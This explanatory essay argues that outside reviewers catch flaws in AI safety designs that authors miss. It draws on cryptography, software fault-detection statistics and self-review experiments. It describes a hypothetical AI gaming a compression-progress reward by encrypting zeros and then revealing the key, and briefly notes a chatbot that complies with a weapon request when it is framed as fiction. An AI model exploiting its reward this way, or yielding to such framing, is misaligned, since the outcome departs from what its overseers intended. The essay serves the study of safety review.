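# Why outside experts may find flaws in AI safety designs that the authors miss

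## What outside review of an AI safety design is

An AI safety design is a plan for making an AI system safe. In an outside review, experts who had no part in making the plan examine it. An early example took place at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, said that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected from the audience that such an AI would earn more reward by building something that encrypts long streams of zeros and then reveals the key.

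A safety design is any scheme meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. It can be a goal for the system to pursue, as in Schmidhuber's case, a training method, a safeguard, or an argument that the system is safe enough. Its author is the person, team or company that made it. A failure mode is a specific way the design can fail to prevent harm, such as Yudkowsky's encrypting device.

### How the compression example works

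Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, described an agent that stores everything it senses, keeps looking for a shorter encoding of that record, and receives reward in proportion to the bits it saves. The reward is for progress, not for compactness as such. He called data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits the observer needs to encode it, and defined how interesting the data $D$ is to an observer $O$ at time $t$ as the rate at which that beauty $B$ grows:

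$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}$$

This rules out two obvious ways to cheat, both of which Schmidhuber named himself. An agent that sits in a dark room has perfectly compressible data but soon has nothing left to learn, so its reward stops. An agent that watches a screen of white noise never compresses its data, so it gets no reward either. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered his talk live, mentioned the dark room and his emphasis on change in the number of bits.

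Yudkowsky's device gets through the gap between the two. Until the key appears, the encrypted zeros look like white noise, and an agent with limited computing power has to store all $n$ bits of them. Afterwards the whole record shrinks to a short note: $n$ zeros, encrypted with this key. If the key is $k$ bits long, the saving is roughly $n - k - \log_2 n$ bits. A stream of a billion bits with a 256-bit key would earn nearly a billion bits of reward, and the agent could then start again with a fresh key. (An agent with unlimited computing power could try every key and compress the stream as it arrived, so the reveal would earn it nothing. Schmidhuber's observer is computationally limited by definition.)

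The account of the exchange comes from Yudkowsky himself, and the live report does not mention it. Schmidhuber's paper is also more modest than the proposal Yudkowsky describes. It treats curiosity as an aid for agents whose real goals come from outside, whereas Yudkowsky recalls a talk that offered compression as the only goal an AI would need. His objection is much stronger against the idea he recalls from the talk.

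### The claim in its original setting

In *AI safety mindset*, a wiki page he edited with others and whose current version dates from 2017, Yudkowsky drew the general lesson that an author's brain may "subtly flinch away from lines of reasoning" that would break the author's own design, even when the author has sincerely resolved to attack it. People should therefore submit safety schemes to outside experts, who "may be more dispassionate" in looking for failure modes. Yudkowsky words this tentatively, and says only that Schmidhuber's brain may have been reluctant to search. He also did not offer outside review as a replacement for self-criticism, and wrote that researchers who wait for other people to break their ideas will not come up with good ones.

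Part of the case for a fresh critic is logical. The claim that maximising some score will produce science implies that every other outcome the AI could bring about scores lower. Repeatedly failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that claim, but a critic who finds one has refuted it. Yudkowsky compared this with the difference between bridges and ciphers. An engineer has to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every possible attack.

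### Schneier's law

Cryptographers had been making a similar complaint about themselves for well over a century. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, wrote in his 1864 memoirs that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering is convinced he can make a cipher that nobody else can solve. Babbage added that cleverer people held this conviction more strongly, and that he had held it himself for years.

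MacTutor's *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes* reprints an embarrassing story Babbage told about himself. He and Davies Gilbert, president of the Royal Society, each believed he had an unbreakable cipher. When they compared notes, they found they had invented the same one, and both took this as confirmation that it was secure. The cipher used two concentric cardboard discs, with the alphabet in order on the outer disc and scrambled on the inner. To encipher a letter, the writer found it on the outer disc, wrote down the letter opposite, and then turned the inner disc until the letter just written stood against *a*, so the substitution changed at every step.

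Many years later, Babbage was explaining the cipher to a friend, Dr Fitton, when he glimpsed a way to break it. Fitton thought the cipher was secure and dismissed the doubt. Babbage asked for a test message, worked out that Fitton's sister had used the wrong rule to encipher it, and solved both that message and a corrected one before the next evening.

This example only partly supports the claim about outsiders. Babbage overrated his own design for years, but he also found the flaw himself. The two other people who considered the cipher were no help, because Gilbert had had the same idea and Fitton simply agreed with him. Distance from the design may have helped Babbage, and so may having a real message to attack.

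The modern wording comes from the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who told amateur designers in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break" (Schneier, 1998). He wrote that it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and that the only way to prove you have done this is to let the best cryptographers spend years trying to break it. Doctorow (2004) later named the idea "Schneier's Law" in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, a speech against copy-protection software, and concluded that the designer of a cipher has to describe it to as many smart people as possible and ask them to break it.

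In his 2011 blog post *Schneier's Law*, Schneier traced the idea back through Babbage and David Kahn's history *The Codebreakers*. The older writers described overconfidence. Schneier thought his own phrasing added that people who make a cipher they cannot break then wrongly treat their failure as evidence that it is unbreakable.

Some invented numbers show how weak that evidence can be. Suppose an amateur can break none of their own sound ciphers and only 5% of their weak ones. A failed attack then multiplies the odds that a given cipher is sound by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If one amateur design in a hundred is sound, the author's failure barely changes that figure. For an expert who can break 60% of their own weak ciphers, the same failure multiplies the odds by 2.5. Schneier allowed for such experts, writing that a cipher is worth looking at if one of the world's best cryptographers made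 it and can't break it. He attributed the strength of his own team's cipher, Twofish, to the more than 1,000 hours the team had spent attacking it. This difference between amateurs and experts is why he asked designers in 2006 what they had broken.

How far any of this applies to AI is debatable. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, a wiki page, puts Schneier's demand to people who claim competence in AI alignment. A commenter there objected that the demand suits cipher design, where "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result a designer can hope for, but that people can say much more in value alignment and in most of cryptography. The objection is partly right, because an author with a proof relies less on other people's failure to break the design. But someone still has to check that the proof covers the right thing. In an example invented by Yudkowsky, a builder proves that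 a password program can output only "Yep" or "Nope", and a cryptographer works out the password from how long each "Nope" takes.

### Review, red teaming and audit

Yudkowsky needed only a description of Schmidhuber's proposal to find the flaw in it. Other kinds of outside review need a working system or access to a company's files.

| Activity | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer produces |
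|---|---|---|
| Review of an argument | A design on paper, or a safety case | Counterexamples and unsupported steps |
| Red teaming | A system to attack | Inputs or actions that made the system fail |
| Audit | Company records, staff interviews, non-public technical information, and claims or standards to check | A judgement on whether the claims are true and the company meets the standards |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its reviewer looks for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step of the argument if valid. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make something fail. People red-team plans as well as running systems, and red teaming a plan overlaps with reviewing an argument.

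Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest definition of an audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for inspecting the leading AI companies. They describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It combines verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power a training run used), with evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the company that runs it. They also propose four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but could rule out material deception by the company at the highest. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

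Audits, safety case reviews and red-teaming catch different problems. An auditor can confirm that a company fully followed its safety policy and still miss a flaw in the policy that an hour of discussion would expose. Someone who only reads the safety case will not learn that staff skipped half the tests it cites. A red team can break a safeguard without finding out whether the company already knew it was weak.

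Outside review can begin before any harm occurs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for reporting AI flaws, distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation.

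Whatever kind of review they do, reviewers can be classed by their relation to the developer. The first party is the developer itself, the second party is a reviewer it hires, and the third party is a reviewer independent of it. Strictly, an outside reviewer is an expert who did not make the design and does not answer to those who did, so a hired firm may or may not qualify, depending on how much control the developer has over it. Writers on AI use "third party" more loosely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be independent third parties, but they also discuss arrangements in which the audited company pays, and they treat the payment as a threat to independence that other funding models could reduce. Calling a published test "third-party" therefore does little to establish its independence unless the reader also knows who paid for it and who controlled which results were released.

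### Why an author might miss a flaw, or keep quiet about it

People who recommend outside review tend to run together three explanations that call for different remedies.

The author may be unable to see the flaw. Yudkowsky gave this explanation when he retold the compression story in a 2016 talk at Stanford, reproduced in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He said that an AI searches a larger space of options than its designer can, or at least a different one, and that the designer's brain throws out options that seem ridiculous before considering them. He did not attribute the problem to silliness. Longpre and colleagues make the related point that developers of AI products cannot identify every critical flaw, particularly when people use a system in settings nobody considered during development. If authors miss flaws for this reason, the remedy is different knowledge or a longer search, which a colleague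 from another team might supply as well as a stranger would.

The author may instead be unwilling to see the flaw, a reaction Yudkowsky described on the wiki page. Brundage and colleagues point to a similar problem in close teams, groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. Extra knowledge does little to overcome this reluctance. The reviewer needs to have no stake in the design, so a rival could do better than a friend.

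Finally, the author may see the flaw but gain by not reporting it. AI companies decide whether their own systems are too risky to release while they compete on speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. When the author already knows about a flaw, an outside reviewer helps only if they can publish the finding without losing income or access.

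The compression case does not show whether Schmidhuber missed the flaw because he was unable to find it or because he was reluctant to look. Yudkowsky stressed reluctance in one account and the size of the search in the other. Schmidhuber had clearly looked for some flaws, since he had already dealt with the dark room and the white noise. Nothing in either account suggests that he had anything to gain from silence.

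### What would count against the claim

A single real case is enough to show that outside experts can find flaws an author missed. A more useful claim to test is that, given the same design and the same amount of time, outside experts find important failure modes that the author does not.

That version could turn out to be false. Authors who set out to attack their own work might find as many flaws per hour as outsiders do. The benefit of review would then come from the extra hours, and a company could get it by giving its own staff more time. Experiments on people checking their own work bear directly on this. Outsiders might also mostly report problems that the author already knew about, or raise false alarms. They might overlook the same flaws as the author because the same things are hard for both, as Gilbert did with Babbage's cipher, and a second opinion would then be worth less than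 it appears. It would also be good evidence against that version if reviewed designs failed in use as often as comparable unreviewed ones. Comparable designs are hard to find, though, because people are more likely to ask for a review of the designs that worry them.

Anecdotes are poor evidence on all of these points. People retell the audience objections that turned out to be right and forget the ones that were wrong, and the flaws that authors catch in their own drafts are rarely published. Public cipher competitions provide better evidence in this respect because the organisers finalise the list of entries before the attacks begin.

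A defender of outside review can also explain away any evidence against it. When a design passes review and later fails, the defender can say that the reviewers were not expert or independent enough. A fair test therefore has to specify in advance who the reviewers are, what they may see and how long they get.

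## Why a second searcher finds flaws the first one missed

Yudkowsky put his comparison of bridges and ciphers in terms of the arithmetic hierarchy, in which logicians rank statements by how "there exists" and "for all" alternate at the front. He likened ordinary engineering to a Σ1 problem and computer security to a Σ2 problem:

$$\text{bridge: } \exists d\ \text{Stands}(d) \qquad\qquad \text{cipher: } \exists d\ \forall a\ \text{Withstands}(d, a)$$

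Here $d$ is a design and $a$ is an attack. One standing bridge proves the first statement, but failed attacks, however many, are only probabilistic evidence for the second. The claim that an AI system is safe is also a "for all" statement, because it means that nothing the system might do, and no way of misusing it, leads to serious harm.

Yudkowsky offered this as a metaphor. Taken literally, it understates what bridges must withstand, which is every load and every storm. Bridges are easier to test mainly because one test settles many cases. A bridge that carries a forty-tonne lorry will also carry a car. Attacks on a cipher can't be ranked this way, and neither can requests to a chatbot. A model that refuses a plain request for help with a weapon may comply when the user presents the request as fiction. Yudkowsky also thought that competent engineers working in good faith mostly produce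 decent bridges, whereas most new cryptographic schemes are insecure, so the same clean test result leaves more doubt about a cipher.

An amateur's failure to break their own cipher is weak evidence that the cipher is secure, because the amateur would miss most flaws. In general, if a searcher would miss a particular flaw with probability $m$, then a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by $m$.

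When a second searcher also finds nothing, multiplying by $m$ again is right only if the second searcher's chance of missing a flaw doesn't depend on whether the first one missed it. In that case, two searchers who each miss 40% of flaws would together miss 16%.

### Why separate searches are not independent

The mathematics comes from work on critical software in the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make software for tasks such as flight control more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that keeping the teams apart does not make their programs fail independently, because some inputs are harder to handle than others and many teams' programs fail on the same hard ones. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson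 soon supported this finding.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails on 25% of tosses. They do so on 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because they share the condition, even though neither coin influences the other.

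One percentage point is a small gap, but the relative gap can be very large when failures are rare. In Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical example, a single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would have cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Because some inputs were harder than others, it cut the rate by a factor of about 100.

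Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to reviewing a safety design. Let $m(x)$ be the chance that a searcher of a given type misses flaw $x$, and average it over all flaws, giving more weight to the ones more likely to be present. If two searchers of that type work separately, the probability that both miss a randomly chosen flaw is

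$$E[m^2] = (E[m])^2 + \text{Var}(m)$$

where $E$ stands for the average and $\text{Var}$ for the variance, a measure of how much $m$ differs from flaw to flaw. The squared average is the figure that simple multiplication gives. The variance comes on top of it, and is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find. A flaw that got past the first searcher is probably one of the hard ones, so the second searcher is more likely than usual to miss it as well. An author who repeats their own search can expect no better than this, and often worse, because the same person brings the same personal gaps to both attempts.

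Repeated searches of the same type tend to miss the same flaws. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, pointed out that most readers spot "adn" far more easily than a misspelling in the title of a German mathematics journal. If each reading had a 90% chance of catching any given misprint, four readings would leave one misprint in 10,000. When Tierney kept the average at 90% but let the chance vary from misprint to misprint, four readings left up to 22 times as many.

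Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the original model to teams that work by different methods. For two searchers A and B with different strengths, the equation becomes

$$E[m_A m_B] = E[m_A]\,E[m_B] + \text{Cov}(m_A, m_B)$$

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to have trouble finding the same flaws. It is negative if the flaws that are hard for A to find are easy for B, and the pair then misses fewer flaws than two independent searchers would.

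### A worked example

Suppose a safety design has two equally common kinds of flaw: coding errors, and loopholes that let the AI score well without doing what its author wanted. The author misses 10% of the coding errors and 70% of the loopholes. One possible reviewer has the same miss rates, and another misses 70% of the coding errors and 10% of the loopholes. Working alone, each of the three misses 40% of all flaws.

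| | Coding errors | Loopholes | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Author and similar reviewer both miss | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| Author and opposite reviewer both miss | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives a 16% chance that both people in either pair miss a flaw. For the similar reviewer, adding the variance of the author's miss rate (0.09) raises that chance to 25%. For the opposite reviewer, the covariance is −0.09, which lowers it to 7%.

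Seven in eight of the flaws the author missed are loopholes. The similar reviewer misses 62.5% of everything the author missed and the opposite reviewer misses 17.5%, although they are equally good at finding flaws in general. The author would need five similar reviewers to catch more of the missed flaws than one opposite reviewer would.

The difference also affects how much a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the design has one such flaw, of either kind. After the author finds nothing, the chance is 29%. It falls to 20% if the similar reviewer then finds nothing, and to under 7% if the opposite reviewer does the second review instead and finds nothing.

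The calculation doesn't depend on who employs the reviewer, and an outsider who trained in the same department as the author could have the same strengths. An author's reluctance to look for loopholes would count only as a higher miss rate. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer could reach a miss rate of zero by calling every line of a design flawed.

### Evidence from railway software

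Littlewood and colleagues tried the model on data from an earlier experiment with railway signalling programs. Psychologists had taught computer science students to find faults either by reading the code or by testing how the program behaved. The students then searched two programs, each with eight planted faults modelled on ones found at real signalling contractors. The results covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the programs. Littlewood and colleagues used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate how many faults different pairs of students would miss.

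| Faults left after | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The two methods had very different weak spots. In the second program, 94% of testers missed a fault that only 15% of checkers missed, and 81% of checkers missed one that only 28% of testers missed. Combining the methods worked better there than it would have if they missed faults independently. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, so the combination did slightly worse than independence would predict, but it still left fewer faults than using either method twice. A reviewer can therefore help without having strengths exactly opposite to the author's. Littlewood and colleagues proved that if using either of two different methods twice would work equally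 well, using each once works better. With more than two such methods, under similar conditions, it is best to divide the effort among them as evenly as possible.

The evidence has some weaknesses, most importantly that none of the students was checking their own work. The experiment therefore supports choosing a reviewer who works differently from the author, but it does not show that authors are worse than outsiders at finding flaws. In addition, the searchers were students, they did not actually work in pairs, and each program had only eight planted faults.

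It is also unclear how often real searchers have opposite strengths. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) wrote that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance between separately written programs in a real application, but they thought the theory justified having people with diverse expertise review a system's requirements. The earlier paper expressed more hope for fault finding than for writing duplicate programs, partly because researchers can measure how often a method misses a given type of fault.

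### When knowledge of the design matters more

One objection is that nobody knows a design as well as its author. An outside reviewer may spend a week learning what the author could have explained in a morning, and may see less of the system. Someone who barely understands a design will miss most of its flaws, whatever their background. Littlewood and colleagues made the same point about duplicate programs, noting that a second method can be very different from the first but so much less reliable that using the first method twice would be better.

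The author normally searches first, so the choice is who should search second. In the worked example, a second search by someone like the author leaves 25% of flaws. Suppose an outsider understands the design less well and misses the same share $u$ of both kinds of flaw. The author and the outsider together leave $0.4u$, which is less than 25% if $u$ is below 62.5%. An outsider who misses 60% of all flaws is therefore still the better second searcher, even though the author misses only 40%. If the outsider misses 80%, the pair would leave 32%, so someone like the author would be the better choice.

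For an outsider of this even kind, the break-even miss rate is

$$u^* = \frac{E[m^2]}{E[m]} = E[m] + \frac{\text{Var}(m)}{E[m]}$$

so it depends on how uneven the author's own abilities are. If the author missed 35% of coding errors and 45% of loopholes, the average would still be 40%, but the break-even point would drop to about 41%. The outsider would then have to be nearly as good as the author. A narrow specialist can also be worth having when the author is uneven. Back in the original example, a reviewer who couldn't find a single coding error would still beat a second insider by finding more than 43% of the loopholes.

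In the railway data, combining testing and checking also works better than testing twice, even for a program known to have many faults that testing is better at finding. Littlewood and colleagues divided the faults into two classes, according to whether the code dealt with particular sections of a train's route. In code that did, testers missed 29% of the faults and checkers missed 70%. For an imagined new program with half its faults in this class, two rounds of testing would leave 19.2% of faults and one round of each method would leave 19.4%. But that calculation treats every fault within a class as equally hard to find, which, as Littlewood and colleagues recognised, makes repeated testing look better than it is. Accounting for the variation between individual faults in their data raises the figure for two rounds of testing to about 23% and barely changes the figure for the mixture.

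An author can narrow the gap by explaining the design to the reviewer, but the equations assume that the two people search separately. A reviewer who starts from the author's account of where the dangers lie may gain the author's knowledge but also overlook the same dangers.

Counting flaws can also favour the wrong reviewer, because some flaws do far more damage than others. A reviewer who finds more flaws will not necessarily prevent more failures. The same equations hold if each flaw is weighted by how often it makes the system fail. For a safety design, the sensible weight would be the harm a flaw could cause, but that is usually much harder to judge than whether the flaw exists.

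### Estimating how many flaws remain

Nobody can measure $m(x)$ for a new AI safety design, because that would take many people searching for flaws that someone had already listed. But a company can observe how much two searchers' findings overlap. Biologists use overlap to estimate animal populations, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. The smaller the share of marked frogs in the second batch, the larger the population is likely to be.

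Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, used the same reasoning for misprints. Suppose a text has $M$ misprints, and two proofreaders notice any given one with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They can expect to find $Mp$ and $Mq$ misprints, with $Mpq$ on both lists. If the actual counts are $a$, $b$ and $c$, it follows that

$$M \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

and Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the number that both missed as $(a-c)(b-c)/c$.

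Suppose an author finds 12 flaws in a design, a reviewer finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The reviewer found half of the flaws the author found. If the reviewer also found half of all the flaws in the design, there are 20 in total. Together they found 16, which leaves 4 that neither found. Geer's (2015) column on measuring computer security, *The Undiscovered*, recommends adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives a total of 19.4.

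Polya called the independence of the two probabilities "an essential assumption", and it fails when the same flaws are hard for both people to find. Both lists then consist mostly of the easy flaws, and the large overlap makes it look as though few flaws remain. The two reviewers from the worked example show how misleading this can be. Suppose the design has 50 coding errors and 50 loopholes, so that the author and either reviewer each find 60 flaws on average.

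| | Author and similar reviewer | Author and opposite reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on both lists | 45 | 27 |
| Flaws on at least one list | 75 | 93 |
| Estimated total | 80 | 133 |
| Estimated number left | 5 | 40 |
| Actual number left | 25 | 7 |

The similar pair appears to have nearly finished when a quarter of the flaws remain, while the opposite pair appears to have a long way to go despite having done much better work. A company that used overlap to decide when to stop reviewing would stop too early with the similar reviewer and too late with the opposite one. Flaws that neither person could ever find do not affect the estimate, because adding another 50 of them to the design would not change any count on the two lists.

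*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six estimators of this kind on inspections of requirements documents that contained a known number of planted defects. The estimators tended to underestimate that number. With two or three inspectors, most were off by more than 20%, and the others occasionally produced wild overestimates. Briand and colleagues recommend a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its typical estimate was still 27% too low. They concluded that inspections with fewer than four people do not give accurate estimates.

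Geer suggested using capture-recapture to estimate how many security holes remain undiscovered, and knew of nobody who had done so. He proposed having three or more independent teams try to break into the same system, then comparing what they found. An AI company could do the same with separate red teams, though it would need at least four, judging by the results of Briand and colleagues.

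## Experiments on people checking their own work

The railway experiment did not show whether authors are worse critics of their own work than strangers. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if a stranger had written them.

Researchers recruited 237 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Each participant solved five logic puzzles, choosing one of five answers to each and writing down a reason. Participants then saw each puzzle again, along with an answer and a reason that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer. On the fourth puzzle, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and reason as the other person's, and told the participant that they had given a different answer.

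Among the people who did not notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment, with 174 people, 58% did.

| Participants who rejected their own argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Their answer was wrong | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Their answer was right | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| All | 56% (60 of 108) | 58% (50 of 86) |

People rejected the bad arguments more often than the good ones, but they still rejected about two in five of the good ones. Across the two experiments, a rejection multiplied the odds that the answer was wrong by only about 1.6. A reviewer this suspicious would find real flaws but also waste a lot of the author's time.

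In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each puzzle, then wrote a justification and could change their answer. At the justification stage, those who were later fooled by the switch changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones, so writing a justification did not help them tell which answers were right. This was already their second look at the puzzles, so their later improvement is unlikely to have come from practice alone.

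About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch, and Trouche and colleagues left them out of these figures. People who had the right answer noticed more often, so the results over-represent people who were bad at the puzzles. A bigger problem is that the switch both made people think the argument was a stranger's and gave them a rival answer to defend. For everyone who had been wrong, that rival answer was the correct one.

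The improvement may therefore come more from disagreeing with an argument than from not having written it. Trouche and colleagues lean toward the view that people check an argument carefully when they dislike its conclusion and superficially when they like it, whoever wrote it. If that is right, an outsider who already believes a safety design works would be nearly as lenient as its author, and a colleague who thinks it is dangerous could be a good critic.

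The participants went easy on their own reasoning even though they earned only 70 cents for about ten minutes' work and had no reputation at risk. Someone who has spent two years on a training method has far more to protect, but also knows the subject much better than people solving unfamiliar puzzles. The experiment does not show which of these differences would matter more.

### What two biases predict about a determined author

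Psychologists have described two biases that could make authors flinch from flaws in the way Yudkowsky described.

The psychologist Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review *Confirmation Bias* defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. He meant something people do without realising it, unlike a lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case. If a company told a safeguard's designer to spend a week trying to break it, confirmation bias would lead the designer to try mostly attacks like the ones it was built to stop, and to read an ambiguous result as a pass. A second week would reassure the designer further without correcting the bias.

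In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the tendency to see biases much more readily in other people than in oneself. In their surveys, people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or their fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how that habit distorts self-ratings. Most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate. This suggests that warning a safeguard's designer about bias would do little, because the designer would agree that designers go easy on their own work but see themselves as an exception.

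Outside reviewers have both biases too, but they usually aren't protecting the same belief. A reviewer who expects to find a flaw, or whose reputation depends on finding one, may read the same ambiguous result as a failure. Travellers rating their own character is also very different from engineers looking at test results, so these predictions need evidence from people who check actual work.

### Proofreading and software testing

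In the early 1990s, psychologists ran a proofreading experiment that separated the effect of writing a text from the effect of knowing it well. Students spent half an hour writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, each looked for errors such as "student like" for "student life" in one of three texts: their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by someone else, or someone else's essay after reading an error-free copy of it.

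The students caught fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others. But they caught more errors in others' essays when they had read the clean copy first, so some familiarity helped. The psychologists repeated the experiment with a two-week gap between writing and proofreading, and concluded that the students' disadvantage with their own essays probably came from extreme familiarity, not from any special effect of having written the text.

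This result supports outside review less than it first appears to. If familiarity is the problem, an author could put the work aside for a few weeks instead of finding a reviewer, though that is hard to do with a safety design that a team works on every day. The best proofreader here was a stranger who knew what the text was supposed to say, which agrees with the earlier point that a reviewer has to understand a design to find its flaws. But anyone who notices a misspelling such as "student like" knows at once that it is wrong, whereas it may take a long argument to show that a training method has a loophole.

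The evidence on programmers is less direct. In one programming course, an instructor ran every student's tests on every other student's program. Students whose programs were correct had written tests that exposed 87% of the flawed programs, compared with 63% for students whose programs were wrong. This would make sense if people who misread an assignment build the misreading into both the program and its tests. But weaker students may also write weaker tests, and the two explanations can't be separated using these figures.

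Having someone else test a program would not always help. In a data structures course, students' tests exercised about 95% of the branches (alternative paths) in their own code but detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs. About 90% of the tests were the same, and nearly all the students had tested only ordinary use, so a classmate would have found few bugs that a student had missed.

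Most of these people were students, but *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978) tested 59 highly experienced professionals. It compared seven ways of finding errors in a small program. The most effective, judged by errors found and cost, was to have two people test the program separately and then pool their findings. People differed enormously in how much they found, so the choice of reviewer could easily matter more than the choice of method. People may also be poor judges of their own success at finding errors. When other researchers asked 23 people which of three techniques had worked best for them, 11 were wrong.

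### Separate people, same mistakes

Even a reviewer with no attachment to a design can make the same mistakes as its author. Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of this, which supported Eckhardt and Lee's argument about separately written programs, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

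Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so distance between the students did not prevent them. Experience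 did not prevent them either, since the student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson studied people writing programs, not reviewing them. Still, someone who would have forgotten the 180-degree case is unlikely to notice that another person forgot it. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They had a detailed specification and a known right answer for every test. AI safety designs often have neither, so shared misunderstandings about what the design is supposed to achieve are more likely.

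One result suggests that authors are not always overconfident. Knight and Leveson asked the students how reliable their programs were, and 21 gave estimates, ranging from 75% to 100%. Most of the programs were more reliable than their authors had estimated.

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, the voting scheme that Eckhardt and Lee had analysed. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. Other researchers have since replicated the main finding, though the number of shared faults varied. According to Shape of Code, programs in later studies failed less often, perhaps because the original programmers were students.

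Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They used 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to compute the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they computed the circle through all three, which can be larger.

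Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three only 419 times. Programs within each of the three languages also failed together on 419 tests. Voting almost eliminated the damage from mistakes peculiar to one program but did little about mistakes that several programs shared.

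### AI models as reviewers

AI developers now routinely use one language model to check another's work. A company might hope to use a competitor's model as a cheap outside reviewer. The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the less useful that review is.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. This weakens the case for expecting better models to be better reviewers of each other, although more accurate models also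 make fewer errors.

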